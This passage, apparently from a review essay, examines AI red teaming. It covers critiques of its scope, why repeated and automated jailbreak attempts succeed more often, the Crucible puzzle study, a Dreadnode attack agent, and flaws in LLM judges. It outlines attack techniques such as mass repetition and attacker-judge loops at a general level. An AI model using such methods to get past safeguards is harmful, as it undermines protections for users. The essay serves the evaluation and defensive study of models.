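Academics criticized the vague scope of red teaming well before these papers. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) examined six published exercises and found no agreement on what red teaming should cover or how to judge its success. They warned that offering it as a cure for every risk came close to "security theater", a show of protection that provides little. Some testers with limited time kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce, so harder attacks could go untried. The survey is now dated as a description of the industry, but teams that count their successes still have an incentive to repeat easy attacks.

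Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that the field concentrates on flaws in models and neglects the people and organisations around them. They propose micro-level red teaming, which examines the model, and macro-level red teaming, which follows the whole system through seven stages, from the first idea to retirement. At the first stage, the red team asks whether the problem needs AI. The 2023 NVIDIA framework also begins with ideation, but none of its seven scenarios takes place at that stage, so the criticism partly applies to it.

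Majumdar and colleagues want engineers to work with lawyers, ethicists and specialists in the product's field. They also want red teams to consider long-term effects, such as changes in how users behave. They have not tried this proposal, and they concede that cybersecurity methods may not transfer to probabilistic systems. Asking early whether a product should exist takes little effort and could save a lot of work. A red team with a few weeks and a test account can't easily study long-term effects, so somebody else will probably have to do that after release.

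Security consultants tend to want more attention on the application. Van Tuyl, a vice president at the consultancy SpecterOps, argues for this in *AI Red Teaming Still Comes Back to Identity, Access, and Attack Paths* (2026). He says that testing models for jailbreaks and bias "matters", but that most organisations build applications around someone else's model. He would start by asking what identity the company gave the system, what it can read, what it can do, and what happens when someone abuses that access. One of his examples is the incident involving Salesloft's chatbot Drift, in which attackers stole credentials and used them to reach other systems and sensitive data. By his account, they needed no special AI exploit.

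Van Tuyl's firm sells this kind of assessment, and his evidence comes from his own work. Still, that evidence fits what NVIDIA's team kept finding in AI applications. His order of priorities is sensible for a company that rents its model and connects it to email and customer records. It works less well for a companionship chatbot with no tools or private data. The answers to all four of his questions could be reassuring, and the chatbot could still encourage a distressed user to harm themselves.

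## Should people or programs carry out the attacks?

Programs should make most of the attack attempts, because a language model can refuse a request dozens of times and then comply. People should still decide what to test, look for new kinds of attack and check the results. Pearce and his co-authors at Dreadnode argue for roughly this division of labour. They also sell software that automates the attacks, which is a reason to check their figures carefully.

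### Why one failed attempt proves little

A model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a prompt on one try and answer it on another. Suppose an attack has a 1% chance of working each time. A tester who tried it once would almost certainly see a refusal, but one who tried it 100 times would have about a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99^100). Even 100 straight failures wouldn't rule out a success rate of nearly 3% per try.

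This calculation assumes the tries are independent, and they may not be. An attacker who learns from each refusal should do better than 63%, but repetition is much harder if the product locks an account after five suspicious messages.

Repeating a simple attack many times can work as well as using a more sophisticated one. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, re-examined a study in which one jailbreaking method succeeded on 89% of requests and another on 31%. The first method had 392 tries at each request and the second had one. With 392 tries, even a 1% chance per try gives a 98% chance of at least one success.

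The team then sent each of 160 requests 50 times to Llama 2 7B, an old Meta model, with the randomness turned up and no jailbreak. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreaks reached 88% against the same model with about as many tries, although that study used a different judge. A program can easily send the same message 50 times, which a person would find tedious.

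### The Crucible study

The main evidence from Pearce's own company is the April 2025 study of Crucible, on which he is the last author. Mulla and colleagues analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 puzzles over 400 days. Users could type into a chat window or send requests from a program, for which the site supplied example code.

The researchers inferred from users' behaviour whether they had worked by hand or used automation. They grouped the attempts into sessions, each a run of submissions by one user to one puzzle with no gap longer than five minutes. They counted a session as automated if it had more than 1,000 requests, or more than 40 within a minute, and as manual if it had 10 or fewer in total. A classifier then sorted the less obvious sessions, mostly by the number of requests, the variety of internet addresses and the regularity of the timing. Two language models, Claude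 3.7 and GPT-4o, read the messages in the sessions it flagged as likely automated and judged whether they were.

This process labelled 868 of 19,823 sessions as automated. Mulla and colleagues admit that it probably mislabelled some sessions in which people were just typing steadily. They also say they counted a session as automated if either model flagged it, but that is inconsistent with the total of 868, because GPT-4o alone flagged 881.

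For the main result, they combined each user's sessions on a puzzle into one user–puzzle pair and checked whether the user ever solved it.

| How the user attacked the puzzle | User–puzzle pairs | Share solved |
|---|---|---|
| Programs only | 160 | 76.9% |
| Programs and by hand | 187 | 63.1% |
| Any automation (the two rows above) | 347 | 69.5% |
| By hand only | About 6,280 | 47.6% |

These are much higher than the 1.97% success rate for a single query. Most people who solved a puzzle failed several times first, and 41.1% of users never solved any.

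Mulla and colleagues say in one place that 5.2% of users used automation, and in another that 5.2% of attacks did. The figure best fits the share of pairs, 347 out of about 6,630. It is far too low for the share of individual attempts, since the busiest user alone sent 37,698 of them, or 18% of the total, presumably with automation. The paper also reports an average of 472.5 attempts per automated session and 8.0 per manual session. But 868 automated sessions averaging 472.5 attempts would total about 410,000, nearly twice the whole dataset, so that average can't cover all of them.

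### Did the programs make the difference?

People who automated picked puzzles about as hard as the ones manual users picked, so the choice of puzzles doesn't explain the gap. If they had solved each puzzle at the rate that manual users did, they would have solved about 48% of them, almost exactly the manual average.

Skill and persistence are harder to dismiss, because users chose their own method. Someone who writes a script to attack a model probably knows more about models than the average visitor and probably cares more about winning. The labels also make the study partly a comparison between people who kept going and people who gave up, because a high request count was one of the main signs of automation, while a visitor who typed five messages and left counts as a manual failure. Half of all users sent 18 attempts or fewer in total.

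That is only partly an objection to automation, since most of what a program offers is the ability to keep trying with little effort. One automated session solved the "popcorn" database puzzle on its 614th attempt, after hundreds of small changes in wording, and few people would have continued that long by hand. By contrast, one manual player got the secret out of another puzzle in 12 attempts by turning the request into a guessing game. Mulla and colleagues did not assign users to a method at random, or even compare them after the same number of attempts, so their results can't separate the effect of the program from that of the person.

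They recommend combining the two methods, with people supplying ideas and programs working through the variations. That is sensible, but their table doesn't support it, because users who mixed methods did worse than those who used only programs. Selection is again the likely reason. People who solve a puzzle by hand have no reason to start coding, so the mixed group is full of people whose first attempts failed.

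The results on speed are even weaker. Successful manual solutions took a median of 1.5 minutes and automated ones 11.6 minutes. The paper describes manual work as 5.2 times faster, although those medians give a ratio of 7.7. As Mulla and colleagues point out, people don't write programs for puzzles they can solve in two minutes, so nearly all the easy successes are manual.

The solve times are no basis for planning a test, partly because they also include any breaks a user took between their first attempt and their success. On one puzzle, "whatistheflag4", the median manual solution took 3.9 minutes and the median automated one 25.8 minutes. But the average was 321 hours for manual solutions and 0.6 hours for automated ones, presumably because some people came back weeks later. For "popcorn", the text gives a manual time of 167 minutes, but the table lists no user who solved it by hand alone.

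### An agent that takes instructions in plain language

Crucible's users had to write their own programs, but the agent that Dheekonda and colleagues presented in May 2026 writes them for the operator. The operator types a goal in plain English, such as testing whether a model will produce malware. The agent then chooses from more than 45 attack methods, writes a Python script, runs it against the target and collects the results.

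Most of the attacks are loops. One model proposes a prompt, the target replies, a second model or a simpler program scores the reply, and the first model uses the score to write a better prompt. At the end, the agent produces a report. The operator can then ask it to try a different attack without explaining the goal again.

In the case study, the agent pursued 68 goals through 674 attacks and 7,727 trials in about three hours, without anyone writing code. Dheekonda and colleagues report an attack success rate of about 85% against Llama Scout.

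They don't define what that 85% counts, but it matches the 573 "findings" the system recorded from 674 attacks. Only 421 attacks, or 62.5%, got full or partial compliance, and the other 253 ended in refusals. The difference between 573 and 421 is 152, exactly the number of findings rated low in severity, so the headline rate seems to count 152 refusals as successes. A customer would do better to use 62.5%, which is still a poor result for the model.

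An automated attacker can vary from run to run, as its target does. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) covers 400 runs of AI penetration testers against the same vulnerable system. Gemini Flash-Lite fully exploited it in 85% of its runs but never reused a stolen password on another service. GPT-4o-mini fully exploited it in only 56% but took 98 different routes in 100 runs. A tester who wants to confirm a known fault would prefer the first model, and one who wants to find as many faults as possible might prefer the second, but both would need more than one run.

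### Can a program mark the results?

Scoring was easy on Crucible because a user either had the secret or didn't. Deciding whether a reply is harmful is much harder. In the Llama Scout study, the same model, Kimi K2, wrote the attacks and judged the replies. Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that such judges can hallucinate or overestimate severity, for example by treating a partial answer with safety warnings as full compliance. A human reviewer can overrule the judge, but Dheekonda and colleagues don't report how many of the 573 findings a person checked.

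A judge's mistakes can distort a success rate considerably. Chouldechova and colleagues set out the arithmetic:

*measured rate = (true rate × share of real successes the judge catches) + ((1 − true rate) × share of failures it wrongly passes)*

In their example, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of the replies from each. But it reports success rates of 60% for one and 46% for the other, because it makes more false alarms on the first and misses more real successes on the second. Similarly, two automated judges often misclassified one of Claude 2.1's safe ways of responding as harmful.

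False alarms matter most when attacks on the target rarely succeed. Suppose a judge catches every successful attack but also wrongly flags 2% of refusals. If 1% of attacks on a model succeed, the judge will flag about 3% of all attacks as successes, and two-thirds of those flags will be wrong. The best models now have success rates around this low, so a person should read the flagged responses before anyone reports a rate.

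The requests need checking too. Chouldechova and colleagues' repetition test used 160 requests from the earlier jailbreak study, and some were barely harmful. One was for tips on using adult dating apps, and a model that answers it hasn't failed. Oathout and colleagues suggest scoring the request separately from the reply, which should catch such cases. They also suggest agreeing on what counts as a violation before testing starts. They count refusing a legitimate request as a failure too, which a program that looks only for harmful replies would miss.

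### From weeks to hours?

Dheekonda and colleagues claim that their agent cuts red teaming from weeks to hours, and write of the Llama Scout test, "Our case study proves it". The test proves that the agent can do the job in hours, but the weeks are an estimate because they did not time anyone doing the same job another way.

The estimate is believable if the alternative is typing each prompt by hand. At one prompt a minute, 7,727 trials would take a person about 129 hours, or more than three working weeks. But professionals already had free tools such as Microsoft's PyRIT and NVIDIA's Garak, which also run unattended once configured. Compared with these tools, the agent mainly saves time on configuration and reporting, which could be a lot for someone who can't code but fairly little for an expert who already has scripts to reuse.

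The three hours also leave out most of the checking. Reading 573 findings at two minutes each would take 19 hours. Dheekonda and colleagues are more careful in their limitations section than in their conclusion. They explain that the test was quick because it used few attack methods and goals, and that full assessments in their own internal work take days. They also concede that they haven't compared the agent's choice of attacks with an expert's. An independent timing would be more persuasive, because all three authors work for Dreadnode and customers need access to its platform to use the agent.

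Dheekonda and colleagues want to keep human operators, who would spend their time deciding what to probe, how to interpret the findings and how much risk to accept. Summaries of two podcast interviews with Pearce add little to this, and they are in the programme makers' words rather than his. In *The Frontlines of Offensive AI Security*, Craig lists as one topic the idea that more "eyes", even artificial ones, find more vulnerabilities. The episode summary for CyberScoop's *Will Pearce on the ever-changing field of offensive AI security* mentions how testing models differs from testing traditional software.

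The wording of a plain-English goal affects how often an attacking model succeeds. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) took instructions from five real exercises and rewrote them to cover different risks at different levels of detail. They gave each version to the same attacking model, for a total of 22,500 attacks. Very general and very specific instructions both worked better than those in between. Instructions with examples had higher success rates, and those that defined the harm had lower ones. With only five original exercises, it is hard to know whether the definitions or something else about the exercises explains the lower rates. The evidence is stronger that two operators could give the same agent the same job in different words and get different success rates, so a red-team report should include the exact instructions.

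### The case for working by hand

Some researchers define red teaming in a way that excludes all this software. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who attacked language models, including security professionals, academics, an artist and someone who did inventory at a weed farm. The researchers concluded that LLM red teaming is limit-seeking, non-malicious, manual, a team effort and dependent on an "alchemist mindset", meaning an acceptance that the work is chaotic and hard to rationalise.

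The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT came out, and the researchers recruited people who were active in online discussions of jailbreaks. They knew of automated attacks but were interested in people writing prompts, so the word "manual" partly reflects whom they chose to study. The study describes well how the activity began, but it is a weak reason to avoid programs in 2026. Derczynski, one of the researchers, is also an author of Garak, an automated scanner.

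NVIDIA drew on this study for its 2025 definition of LLM red teaming, and calls the work "artisanal". A skilled tester may back off when a model seems about to refuse, and keep pushing when it seems close to complying. NVIDIA aims to discover what can go wrong, and one failure is enough to show that a failure is possible, so on this view success rates hardly matter. That works for discovery, but a company that wants to know whether last week's fix helped has to count how often attacks succeed.

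Zhang, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming*, worry more about what automation does to the testers. They compare red teaming to content moderation, where social media companies automated to save money and moderators had to work faster without more support. The software also made mistakes where context mattered, such as removing pictures of breastfeeding and missing hate speech in Myanmar. Zhang and colleagues want tools that build testers' skills and leave them in control, for instance by generating variations on an expert's prompt.

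They argue from analogy and don't measure any red team's results. They also accept that automation can spare people from reading distressing material, which is a benefit when the attacks try to elicit content about self-harm. Still, the concern about skills is reasonable, because if programs handle all the routine attacks, junior testers will get less of the practice that teaches them to notice when a judge is wrong.

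Good human attackers can still compete with automated ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them beat an automated attack by 75% to 69%, and the other two did worse than it, though the researchers caution that people put different amounts of effort into different scenarios. The security company Gray Swan is offering $300,000 in prizes for new ways to jailbreak leading models (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

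NVIDIA sensibly combines people and programs. Its testers look for new attacks by hand, and when one works, they store it in Garak, which can then try it against other models. People do the laborious work of finding each attack only once, and Garak can repeat the attack as often as needed.
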